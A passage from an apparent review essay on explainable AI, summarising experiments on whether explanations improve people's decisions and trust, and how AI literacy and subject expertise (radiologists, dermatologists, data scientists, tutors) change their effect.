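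A few unusual results produced most of the disagreement. When Haag removed five of them, I² fell from 50% to 15%, while the average stayed at about 0.10. Those five could be flukes or could come from the tasks or people for which explanations matter most. Haag could not examine some obvious possible explanations for the differences, including AI literacy (roughly what experiments on AI knowledge measure) and trust, because too few studies reported them in a usable form.

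### Explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies to examine the common assumption that people trust an AI system more if it is explainable. They found a statistically significant positive correlation, which they call moderate, and concluded that explainability contributes to trust but is not the main influence on it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.3, a common benchmark for "moderate", would mean that explainability accounts for only 9% of the variation in trust statistically.

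In individual experiments from Haag's set, explanations did not always improve both trust and performance. At the art festival, they improved people's judgements of mushrooms but not their trust in the app. In an experiment on credit ratings and reoffending, explanations raised trust, but their effect on accuracy depended on the method used to generate them.

The usual measures of trust also limit what such a correlation can show. According to *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), researchers typically ask people to rate their own trust. Few medical studies have measured behaviour instead. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) defines trust as "perceived confidence in a system's competence", and lists 29 studies that measured it but only two that measured reliance.

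A questionnaire can show that users' trust went up, but not whether the increase was warranted. Suppose a bank has two lending models, one right 95% of the time and the other 60%. Good explanations would raise loan officers' trust in the first model and lower it in the second. Across both models, the correlation between explanation and trust could then be zero, even though every explanation had helped the officers judge how far to trust the model. Reassuring explanations that raised trust in both models would produce a positive correlation, but would leave the officers overtrusting the worse one.

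Feeling that they have understood may be enough to raise people's trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust. The more a person's perceived understanding rose, the more their trust tended to rise.

Measuring behaviour instead of attitudes solves only part of the problem, because relying more on an AI is an improvement only where its advice is right. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* recorded how often people relied on the AI. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values raised reliance significantly compared with no explanation, while counterfactuals that gave a single value did not. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Guo and colleagues, who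 re-analysed that experiment, say that explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, with no detectable gain overall.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises the possibility that, in studies where explanations improved performance, they may have done so only by convincing people to follow the AI blindly. Haag's 0.09 is about the size of the gain made by the loan officer whose score rose from 73 to 74 by following the AI blindly.

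### What a small average leaves open

A small average effect could mean that explanations do very little for anyone, or that large gains and losses nearly cancel out. Suppose that half the officers in every study know finance and get five more files right with an explanation, while the other half don't and get three fewer right. The average gain is one file, or 0.1 standard deviations, and the studies agree because they all have the same mix of officers. The average and the agreement would be the same if every officer had gained exactly one file, so a low I² would not rule out large differences between users.

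Comparing studies can suggest where such differences lie, but the results have not been consistent. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Neither the presence of an explanation nor the type of participant significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, and found that both factors mattered. Compared with working alone, people gained more when the AI explained itself (p = 0.002), and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less than other participants.

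The newer models may give more useful explanations. But the 2026 analysis compares people who had AI help with people who had none, so, unlike Haag's second comparison, it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. Studies with explanations may also have used stronger models or easier tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-analysed the 2024 collection to see whether people and AI together beat the better of the two working alone. When participants saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did worse, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they saw explanations and learned the right answer after each case, it tended to do better, by 0.30, though the interval for that figure includes zero. Berger and colleagues conclude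 that explanations help only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, and it would mean that a single average had combined a benefit with a harm. But the positive figure is based on only 24 results, and none of the 74 papers in the collection had compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment.

To find out whether explanations affect two kinds of user differently, researchers have to give or withhold explanations at random within each group and then compare the effects. About 200 participants would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between the finance-trained officers and their colleagues. If the true differences are closer in size to Haag's average, an experiment would need thousands of participants.

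## Does knowing how AI works help people read an explanation?

Knowledge of AI may affect how well people understand an explanation, because most explanations use the vocabulary of the people who build models. Suppose a lending model gives applicants an average 60% chance of repaying, but gives one applicant only 35%. A SHAP chart might divide the 25-point gap into −30 for a missing credit history, −5 for the size of the loan and +10 for income. These numbers only explain how this prediction differs from the average, but a reader who has never studied the method could easily conclude that a credit history would add 30 points to the applicant's score. Finding the new score would require running the model again with a credit history added to the application.

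People who know how such methods work should find the chart easier to decode. They should also know when to doubt it, since another method might have divided the gap differently. *XALIGN* (2026), which describes a tool that shows feature attributions alongside rules extracted from a model, provides a little evidence for the first claim. In a small evaluation, people with a background in explanation methods connected the two displays more readily than a meteorology data expert who knew less about those methods. But even the people with that background struggled to work out why the model had made a particular prediction.

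### Three robots and a river of lava

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 undergraduates on an AI course with 83 online workers who had no AI background. The researchers confirmed the difference with a knowledge test, and the groups were similar in age and education. Participants imagined they were stranded on another planet and needed a robot to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots succeeding and failing at the task. The same algorithm controlled all three robots and their actions were identical, so only their explanations differed.

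The algorithm, a simple form of reinforcement learning, estimates how good each available action is and picks the one with the highest value. At one point, the robot had to wait for a gap between the boulders. Participants saw three explanations of this:

- *Reasons*: a sentence about needing to wait patiently for a break between the boulders. A separate neural network wrote these sentences to sound like a person thinking aloud.
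- *A plain statement*: "I will stand still."
- *Numbers*: the algorithm's five values, numbered 0 to 4 but otherwise unlabelled. The highest was about 2.07, for action 4, which must therefore have been standing still.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities and wrote down why. In the table, "level" means the difference between two robots was not statistically significant.

| Quality | Students of AI | People with no AI background |
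|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot | Reasons first, the other two level | Reasons and statement level, numbers last |
| Friendliness | Reasons, statement, numbers | Reasons, statement, numbers |
| Intelligence | Reasons, numbers, statement | All three level |
| Deserving a second chance | Reasons first, the other two level | Reasons and statement level, numbers last |
| Understandability | Reasons, statement, numbers | Reasons and statement level, numbers last |

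The students thought the numbers robot was harder to understand than the plain-statement robot, but more intelligent. Their written answers suggest why. Many took the numbers as a sign that the robot was following an algorithm and so must be logical, even though they couldn't follow the logic. Some thought they could use the numbers to debug the robot later. A small minority worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number, and even fewer guessed what the values were.

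Some of the online workers were impressed for nearly the opposite reason. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Others associated numbers with precision. But this group mostly preferred the plain statements, which they used to check that the robot was doing what it said it would. The researchers had included those statements only as a baseline and hadn't expected anyone to find them useful as explanations.

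Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups placed unwarranted faith in numbers, and that the AI group was more prone to it. The first conclusion seems right, at least for intelligence, because the robots all made their decisions the same way. The second is less certain. The researchers found no significant difference when they directly compared how highly the two groups ranked the numbers robot for intelligence (p = 0.18). The students in the AI group did rank it higher for confidence, second chances and understandability, but they may have had some reason to. They had recently taken exams on this kind of algorithm, and the numbers were the only explanation that came directly from the robot's decision process. The written reasons, which the students ranked first for everything, came from a network that had no part in the decision.

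The students expected too much from numbers they mostly couldn't read. The values show which action the robot rates highest, but not how it arrived at that rating, which someone debugging it would want to know.

The experiment's rankings measure perceptions, and participants didn't have to predict the robot's next move, so the results don't show which group understood the robots better. The university students and online workers also differ in more than their knowledge of AI, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that knowledge. Researchers could do so by teaching a randomly chosen half of a group about AI, but neither this study nor any of those below did.

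### Do professionals do better?

People who build models for a living might read explanations more critically than people who have taken only one undergraduate course, but an early test of this was discouraging. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore a model that predicted from 1994 census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP, and the others used a tool that displays a model simple enough for people to read directly.

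The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For one of them, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average for the whole dataset. Data scientists often fill gaps in their records with an average, and here doing so made the model's predictions jump at age 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong. Another saw the jump and didn't know the reason for it, but decided it made sense because the explanation clearly showed it. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding one. The participants still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

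Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but few said that anything looked suspicious. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards thinking the model was ready for use. More experienced data scientists were less likely to favour using a model with nonsensical explanations. So experience seems to have helped somewhat, but knowing machine learning was not enough to stop people misreading the tools. The study had no comparison group without that knowledge, so we can't tell how much worse other people would have done.

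*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, including Kaur, 2026) compared 12 expert data scientists with 11 novices. Even the novices knew some machine learning, and 21 of the 23 participants had a master's degree or a doctorate. Participants used SHAP charts and a tutorial to explore a model that predicted which passengers survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, and they thought aloud as they worked. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

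The novices got 80.9% of the questions right and the experts 74.2%. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers, averaging 5.95 and 6.1 out of 7.

This is very weak evidence that novices read explanations better than experts. The novices scored 6.7 points higher, or two-thirds of a question, but scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 17 points. These figures give a 95% confidence interval from about 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 in the novices'. A study would need about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 6.7 points. The experts probably had no large advantage on these questions.

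Naqvi and colleagues attribute the scores more to working style than to ability. The novices went through the SHAP charts one by one, asked what the colours and axes meant, and went back to the charts before answering. The experts started with hypotheses about the data and used SHAP to check them. They studied one chart of each type and skimmed the others, and some stopped once they felt they understood enough.

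The transcripts support this account, but the time records support it only partly. Both groups spent about a third of the session on the SHAP charts. The clearest difference was in the tutorial, which took up 12.1% of the novices' time (about eight minutes) and 8.7% of the experts' (about six). People also had to interpret explanations to answer the questions, which gave an advantage to anyone who had read the charts closely. Kaur's earlier exercise required people to notice faults, and the experts' habit of checking the data themselves might have helped them more there.

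### Doubting the right thing

Participants' comments as they worked were more informative than their scores. Novices tended to treat SHAP as the truth about the model, and some trusted it over their own intuition. That is risky when readers can't be sure they read the chart correctly. One novice recalled a SHAP chart as showing that men on the *Titanic* were more likely to survive, while another used a chart to answer that women were. Women actually survived far more often than men.

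The experts were more sceptical. They wanted to know how SHAP calculated its values, compared its output with what they already knew, and often used their own code instead. But even after the tutorial, one expert could not tell whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope, the amount the prediction changes when a feature goes up by one unit. It is actually one feature's share of the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, like the −30 in the lending example.

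The units make this harder, and even a reader who knows a lot about training models may not know how to interpret them. For this type of model, SHAP charts usually show *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. On that scale, −0.86 means the feature multiplied the passenger's odds of survival by about 0.42, which would turn a 50% chance into about 30%.

Several experts also blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model. Only two of the 12 distinguished these problems from flaws in SHAP and saw that the charts could help find them. If a chart shows that a model relies too much on a few unusual passengers, it may be correctly revealing a problem with the model. Rejecting the chart for that reason is a mistake, as is believing a misleading one. General knowledge of machine learning made these experts skeptical, but many did not know enough about SHAP to judge what to doubt.

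A general course on AI might therefore make people more cautious about explanations without making them better at reading them. Practice with the charts themselves may help, since the novices who misread the more complex ones early on became more accurate during a session of just over an hour.

### How do researchers know who knows about AI?

All these comparisons depend on sorting people correctly, which Naqvi and colleagues found difficult. They first advertised on Reddit and LinkedIn, and received 400 responses with high scores on a validated, objective test of AI literacy. But most of the people they interviewed from this group lacked the knowledge their scores implied, and were using generative AI during the study. They may have used it on the test as well. A self-assessment questionnaire was no more useful, because almost everyone rated their own AI literacy highly.

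The researchers discarded that round. They recruited again through university newsletters, professional groups and personal contacts, and before the task they interviewed participants about their experience. They moved a few participants between the expert and novice groups because their interviews didn't match their test scores. Interviewing everyone is a sensible precaution in a study of 23 people, but it would be very expensive in a study of several hundred.

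Larger studies therefore tend to rely on what people say about themselves. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, asked 410 human resources managers in Germany to rate their own AI literacy, and divided them into low, medium and high groups. The managers first saw a dashboard, copied from a real product, on which an AI had ranked job applicants without giving reasons. They then saw it again with one of three kinds of explanation. Each time, they rated the dashboard and answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five factual statements, such as that the second-ranked applicant had more suitable skills.

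Managers with medium or high literacy gave the dashboard better ratings for qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness once it had explanations. Those with low literacy showed no significant change. Explanations did not improve factual understanding overall, but there was one large exception, among managers who saw which features had mattered most:

| Self-rated AI literacy | Correct answers out of 5, without explanation | With important features shown |
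|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.70 | 2.48 |
| Medium | 2.75 | 2.95 |
| High | 1.98 | 3.35 |

Only the change in the last row is statistically significant. It suggests that people need AI knowledge to use a feature attribution, but the high-literacy managers' unusually low starting score weakens that evidence. Before they saw the explanation, they scored little better than the average of 1.67 correct answers expected from random guessing. Managers with equally high literacy in the other two experimental groups did better on the same dashboard. If this group's low start was partly bad luck, its score would probably have risen the second time even without an explanation.

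Kalff and Simbeck also suspect overconfidence, because managers who rated their AI literacy highly tended to understand the dashboards less well. Confident people may be less willing to answer "you can't tell", which was the right answer whenever the dashboard left something out. If so, the questionnaire may have measured confidence as well as knowledge of AI. Among managers with low literacy who saw counterfactual explanations, the average number of correct answers fell from 2.93 to 2.36 (p = 0.03).

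*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that people with expert-level familiarity with AI trusted misleading explanations less than people with no familiarity (4.21 against 4.72 out of 7). However, both groups were tiny, and the 4.72 comes from only 29 ratings, about as many as one participant gave.

### Using AI is different from knowing how it works

Researchers can also ask people how often they use AI, which is easier to report accurately than how well they understand it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* reports an August 2026 experiment in which 128 online participants were asked how often they used AI in general and explanation tools in particular. They rated each of seven explanation charts, including SHAP plots and heatmaps, once alone and once with a written explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the explanations from an image of each chart and some background on the task.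 The text raised average perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26, both on five-point scales.

More frequent AI users gained more trust from the text, while more frequent users of explanation tools gained less trust and less perceived understanding. Those who used explanation tools more also rated their understanding higher overall, so they may have had less to gain from help with the charts. The result for general AI use is harder to explain. People who use chatbots a lot may be more comfortable with chatbot-written text, but that doesn't require knowing how models work.

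Even these simple questions may not have separated people well. About 59% of participants said they used explanation tools at least once a week. That seems high for a general online sample, and some people may have counted any chatbot that gives reasons for its answers. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, though average gains were about the same among those who did.

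The study measured only perceptions, and the text could have raised trust without helping people read the charts. The researchers had told the model to mention improvements in accuracy where it had information about them. Its explanation of a heatmap of a circuit board, for example, ended with a statement that such heatmaps had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Someone who skipped the explanation of the colours could still find that reassuring. The frequent users of explanation tools may have gained less because they could already read the charts, or because they were harder to reassure. Testing whether they read the charts correctly would help show which.

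## Does knowing the subject help people use an explanation?

An experienced loan officer may know a great deal about borrowers without ever having heard of SHAP. There are two opposite expectations about how such subject knowledge affects the use of explanations.

Knowing the subject helps people use explanations partly because it lets them check them. Suppose a chart shows that a lending model rejected an applicant mainly because she has no credit history. An experienced officer may see from the file that she recently moved from another country, where she repaid several loans, and overrule the model. A trainee with the same chart may not think of this. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about identifying birds. An ornithologist knows how the males and females of a species differ, where the birds live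 and when they migrate, and can check the AI's answer against this knowledge.

The other expectation is that experts need explanations less and give them less weight. The officer may have noticed the missing credit history before opening the chart, and may trust her own judgement over any model's. The trainee has more to learn from the chart and fewer reasons to reject it.

Experts may benefit more from an explanation when the AI is wrong, because they are better able to check it, while novices may benefit more when the AI is right, because they need more help. Which group appears to benefit more in an experiment may therefore depend on how often the AI makes mistakes.

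### X-rays with advice that was always correct

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who have less training in reading X-rays. Each doctor reviewed eight cases, each with a short patient history, a chest X-ray and a suggested diagnosis. Sometimes the suggestion came with an explanation, a mark on the X-ray showing where the condition was visible. The advice was always correct, and the researchers labelled it as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist.

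The marks raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7% (p = 0.042) and the radiologists' by 3.4% (p = 0.12). With marked X-rays, the non-radiologists did about as well as the radiologists.

This fits the expectation that novices need explanations more, but it is weak evidence for it. Only one of the two gains is statistically significant, but that doesn't mean they differ significantly from each other. The gains differ by about 2.3, with a margin of error of about 7 in either direction (estimated from the p-values), so the marks may have helped both groups equally.

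The radiologists also had less room to improve. Suppose that without the marks, the radiologists would have got 90% of cases right and the other doctors 80%, and that the marks prevented a quarter of each group's errors. The radiologists would gain 2.5 percentage points and the other doctors 5, although the marks were equally effective for both. On the hardest case in the experiment, which many radiologists got wrong, the marks seem to have helped them considerably too.

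Because the advice was always correct, a doctor who accepted all of it without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. So we can't tell from the results whether doctors used the marks to check the diagnosis or just found marked advice more persuasive. The non-radiologists did rate marked advice as better (by 0.24 points out of 7), while the radiologists' ratings barely changed.

### X-rays with some wrong advice

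In 2022, researchers in the United States ran a similar experiment in which the AI could be wrong. They gave 220 doctors advice from a simulated AI assistant. Of these doctors, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor saw eight cases, six with correct advice and two with incorrect advice. Some doctors saw local explanations, which were boxes around the important regions of the X-ray. Others saw global explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested diagnosis.

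When the advice was correct, doctors made the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical examples. When it was wrong, they were right only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time. Six of every eight pieces of advice were correct, so overall accuracy was about 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with examples. A doctor who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, so the boxes brought doctors up to about that level. The boxes also made doctors quicker to go along with the advice, whether or not it was right.

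The effect of expertise matched neither expectation. The AI stated its confidence in each diagnosis, from 65% to 94%. When its advice was correct, boxes led to better results than examples for non-radiologists only when the AI's confidence was high, and for radiologists only when it was low. Perhaps non-radiologists accepted the advice because of the high percentage and tight box, while radiologists needed no help with clear cases but benefited from being shown where to look in doubtful ones. This is a guess, and the evidence for the pattern is not strong (p = 0.04 after adjusting for the number of tests). The researchers also drew tighter boxes when the AI was more confident, so it is hard to say whether doctors were responding to the percentage or the box.

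The radiologists were better than the other doctors at noticing bad advice, judging by how much more useful they rated correct advice than incorrect advice. But each doctor saw only two cases with incorrect advice, so the experiment had little chance of showing whether either kind of explanation helped radiologists reject that advice. It also had no group that saw advice without an explanation.

### When can experts catch the AI's mistakes?

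*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) included such a group in two experiments with professionals. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. The inspection figures that GPT-5.6 Sol added to its heatmap explanation in the experiment described earlier came from this factory experiment. In the second, 113 American radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from a real AI model, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap of the regions that had most influenced it. *Balanced accuracy* in the table is the average of accuracy on images with a defect or lesion and accuracy on images without one.

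| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps improved both groups' accuracy, but only the factory workers got better at judging when to rely on the AI. They accepted more of its correct predictions and rejected more of its wrong ones, and 73% of those with heatmaps outperformed the AI alone. The radiologists accepted more of both the correct and the wrong predictions, and their accuracy rose because the AI was usually right.

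The radiologists had far more formal training than the factory workers, so training alone doesn't enable people to catch an AI's mistakes. The difference may be that the workers could check the heatmap against a picture of a faultless product, which was shown next to each image. If the heatmap highlighted a spot where a component seemed to be missing, they could compare the two pictures. A radiologist looking at a highlighted shadow on a lung still has to decide whether it is a lesion. The radiologists also had good reason to be cautious, since missing a lesion is worse than raising a false alarm. They found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions whether or not they had heatmaps, but they raised fewer false alarms with them.

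In these experiments, an expert had to decide whether the AI's answer was wrong, but an explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right. Morrison and colleagues tested this with 136 people whose knowledge of birds varied. Participants first identified a bird from a photograph on their own, then saw the AI's answer with either a written explanation or three similar photographs, and answered again. Some explanations did not fit the AI's answer, for example because they described the wrong markings.

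The wrong explanations made people less accurate, and Baer and colleagues report that the harm was greatest among non-experts. This is the clearest support for the idea that subject knowledge lets people check explanations. Someone who knows that a species has a yellow throat can ignore an explanation that says it is red and still accept the identification. A beginner may reject a correct identification because the photograph doesn't match the description, or may learn the wrong description. Baer and colleagues also describe an experiment on architectural styles in which people who had seen incorrect explanations did worse when they later did the task without the AI.

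### Years in the job

Researchers who compare radiologists with other doctors are comparing specialties. Others compare people within a profession by their experience, and have found little difference.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to decide whether 16 magnified images of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The dermatologists first saw an AI's diagnosis of each image, then reviewed the same images with an explanation added. The explanation named features that dermatologists use in diagnosis and showed where they were in the image. Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation (p = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

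With so few images, one changed answer could move a dermatologist's score by about six points, so some of those gains and losses must be due to chance. The dermatologists also always judged the images without explanations first. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors don't remember medical images well, but a second look at a difficult mole could still help without an explanation.

The dermatologists' experience had no detectable relationship with how much they gained (a correlation of −0.08, p = 0.55). The sample of 61 makes a strong relationship unlikely, but there could still be a modest one in either direction. Beginners have more room to improve, while experienced dermatologists are better able to check the explanation, so these effects may also have cancelled out.

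An earlier experiment by Chanda's group found that more experienced dermatologists gained more from explanations. It measured experience by how often they used a dermatoscope, the magnifying instrument that produces these images, and whether they did research with it. The 2025 experiment instead counted years as a dermatologist. Someone can practise for 20 years and rarely use the instrument, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Suresh and colleagues call practice with a tool "instrumental knowledge", and it may be more useful than seniority for judging an explanation of what the tool shows.

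The 2025 experiment also tracked the dermatologists' eyes and found that the gaze of more experienced ones paused on fewer points, both with and without explanations. They apparently needed to look less to get the same benefit. Regardless of experience, dermatologists' gaze paused more often when they disagreed with the AI. With explanations, it paused about 23 times per image when they disagreed and about 17 times when they agreed.

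### Written reasons for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested explanations that a language model had written. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal, ranging from easy to difficult, each with a short description and one or two scans, and asked them to type a diagnosis. One randomly chosen group had no help. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, in one of three formats:

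- *Plain output* gave one diagnosis, with little or no explanation.
- A *differential diagnosis* listed the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification. Doctors often reason this way themselves.
- A *chain of thought* set out a series of reasoning steps leading to one diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help, in points (95% interval) | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
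|---|---|---|---|
| Plain output | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% for the first item, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. The last column supports this when the chain of thought is compared with the differential diagnosis, which radiologists followed much too readily. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the chain of thought as with the plain output, which gave almost no reasoning, so there is no sign that reading the reasoning helped them catch errors.

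Asking GPT-4 for a chain of thought also made its diagnoses more accurate, which would help radiologists even if they ignored the reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for GPT-4's correctness, radiologists still did better with the chain of thought. But when they included only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists scored 94.0% with the chain of thought and 95.8% with the differential diagnosis. That comparison leaves out many of the cases where advice could have made a difference, so it is uncertain how much the format itself contributed.

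The results were similar for radiologists with less than 12 years' experience and those with more, and for specialists diagnosing cases in their own field, who scored 13.0 points higher with the chain of thought than without help. This is useful evidence that the benefit is not confined to beginners. But dividing 101 people by both format and experience leaves only about a dozen in each group, which is too few to show reliably that experience makes no difference.

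Even the less experienced people in this trial were qualified radiologists, and the whole sample averaged 13.6 years in medicine. The doctors in the 2022 experiment with boxes and typical examples had a median of three years in practice, and about 82% were still in training. A "radiologist" in one experiment might therefore count as a novice in the other.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested whether four types of explanation helped people understand an AI model, recognise when it was uncertain and adjust their trust to its performance. They had 782 people predict whether a defendant would reoffend, which most people feel they know something about, and another 561 predict what kind of forest covers a piece of land, a less familiar subject for most people. The effects differed greatly between the tasks, and on the forest task many of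 the explanations did not help with any of the three.

This suggests that people need some knowledge of a subject before an explanation can help them. If someone doesn't know how altitude affects trees, being told that altitude contributed most to a prediction gives them no reason to accept or doubt it. However, the two tasks also differ in their data, their models and how much people care about the answer. And *Are Explanations Helpful?* distinguishes the tasks by how knowledgeable people feel. Many people have confident opinions about crime, but feeling knowledgeable can be a poor guide to what someone knows.

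Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, kept the task more consistent. Their AI identified handwritten numerals and explained its answers with examples. The numerals were either the familiar 0 to 9 or those of Kannada, a language of southern India. Familiarity affected how long the 96 participants took, whether they thought the AI was correct and how helpful they found the examples. A person's knowledge can also vary from one question to the next within a task, which an overall label such as "novice" doesn't show.

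### Do explanations make clinicians trust AI more?

Explanations might persuade experts to trust advice they may otherwise discount. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten studies of this question in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*. Five studies found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that the result depended on factors such as the form of the explanation.

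The five positive results out of ten are less encouraging than they sound, because all the studies had at least a moderate risk of bias and most asked clinicians to report their own trust. Some of the positive results also come from surveys rather than experiments. One survey found that doctors in Taiwan who considered an AI's results more explainable were also more inclined to trust it. The count also depends on what qualifies as trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues list Gaube's X-ray experiment as showing no effect, which is true of the doctors' confidence in their diagnoses, but the doctors as a whole rated the advice more highly when it came with an explanation.

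The interviews in the review may be more informative than the count. In one study, physicians and pharmacists who worked with cancer treatments often skipped explanations because they were uninterested, found them repetitive or irrelevant, or didn't want to delay the decision. Others read the explanations but misapplied them because they misunderstood them or were looking for support for what they already thought. An expert who reads this way isn't using their knowledge to check the AI. In a follow-up with 41 practitioners, explanations made them more inclined to accept recommendations but didn't help them identify the wrong ones.

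*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Feature attributions such as heatmaps often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations that used examples or medical concepts, like those in Chanda's experiment, were more often associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions. The reviewers call this evidence "methodologically fragile", and they classed any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

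### Experts who reject good advice

An expert who is more accurate than the AI should often overrule it. Underreliance is a problem when the AI is more accurate than the expert. In the GPT-4 trial, the model alone outscored every group of radiologists, so on average the radiologists would have done better by accepting its diagnoses.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online participants who were not tutors. After a short lesson on how to praise students well, everyone judged whether a tutor's words to a student were effective praise. GPT-4 advised them and was right 80% of the time. Sometimes it gave only its answer, and sometimes it added written reasons, highlighted the important words, or did both.

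| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with the AI's answer only | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Correct with the answer, reasons and highlighting | 72.9% | 76.8% |
| Wrong when the AI was right (with reasons and highlighting) | 16.0% | 8.3% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong (with reasons and highlighting) | 71.8% | 83.9% |

The tutors rejected more of the AI's good advice and the non-tutors accepted more of its bad advice. Since the AI was usually right, the non-tutors scored higher. If both groups had behaved the same way with an AI that was less than about 61% accurate, the tutors would have scored higher. The experiment therefore shows only that following a fairly accurate AI leads to higher scores, not that novices use AI better than experts do.

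Tutors and non-tutors did equally well without AI, so this difference can't be due to one group having more room to improve. Either the tutors' training gave them no measurable advantage at this task, or the short lesson let the others catch up. The tutors were less willing to accept advice but no better at judging praise. Their training may not explain this reluctance, though, because they were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39.

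Subject training affected how much people relied on the AI, but apparently not how much they benefited from its explanations. Adding reasons and highlighting to the AI's answer raised both groups' scores by 2.6 points, a gain too small to be statistically significant. Across all participants, the written reasons made people more likely to follow both good and bad advice, while highlighting had no clear effect on either.

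Experts may also become less receptive as they use a system. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped considering the AI's results because weighing them against their own judgement was so demanding. In the paper's own experiment, people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI's help. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less and less of its advice, even though all of it was sound. The decline was smaller when the AI advised on only some of the decisions.

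Wolczynski and colleagues did not vary the explanations, but their result suggests a problem with explaining advice to confident users. Each explanation gives them one more thing to evaluate, which could make the advice more tiresome for an expert who already finds it so.

### People who overrate their own skill

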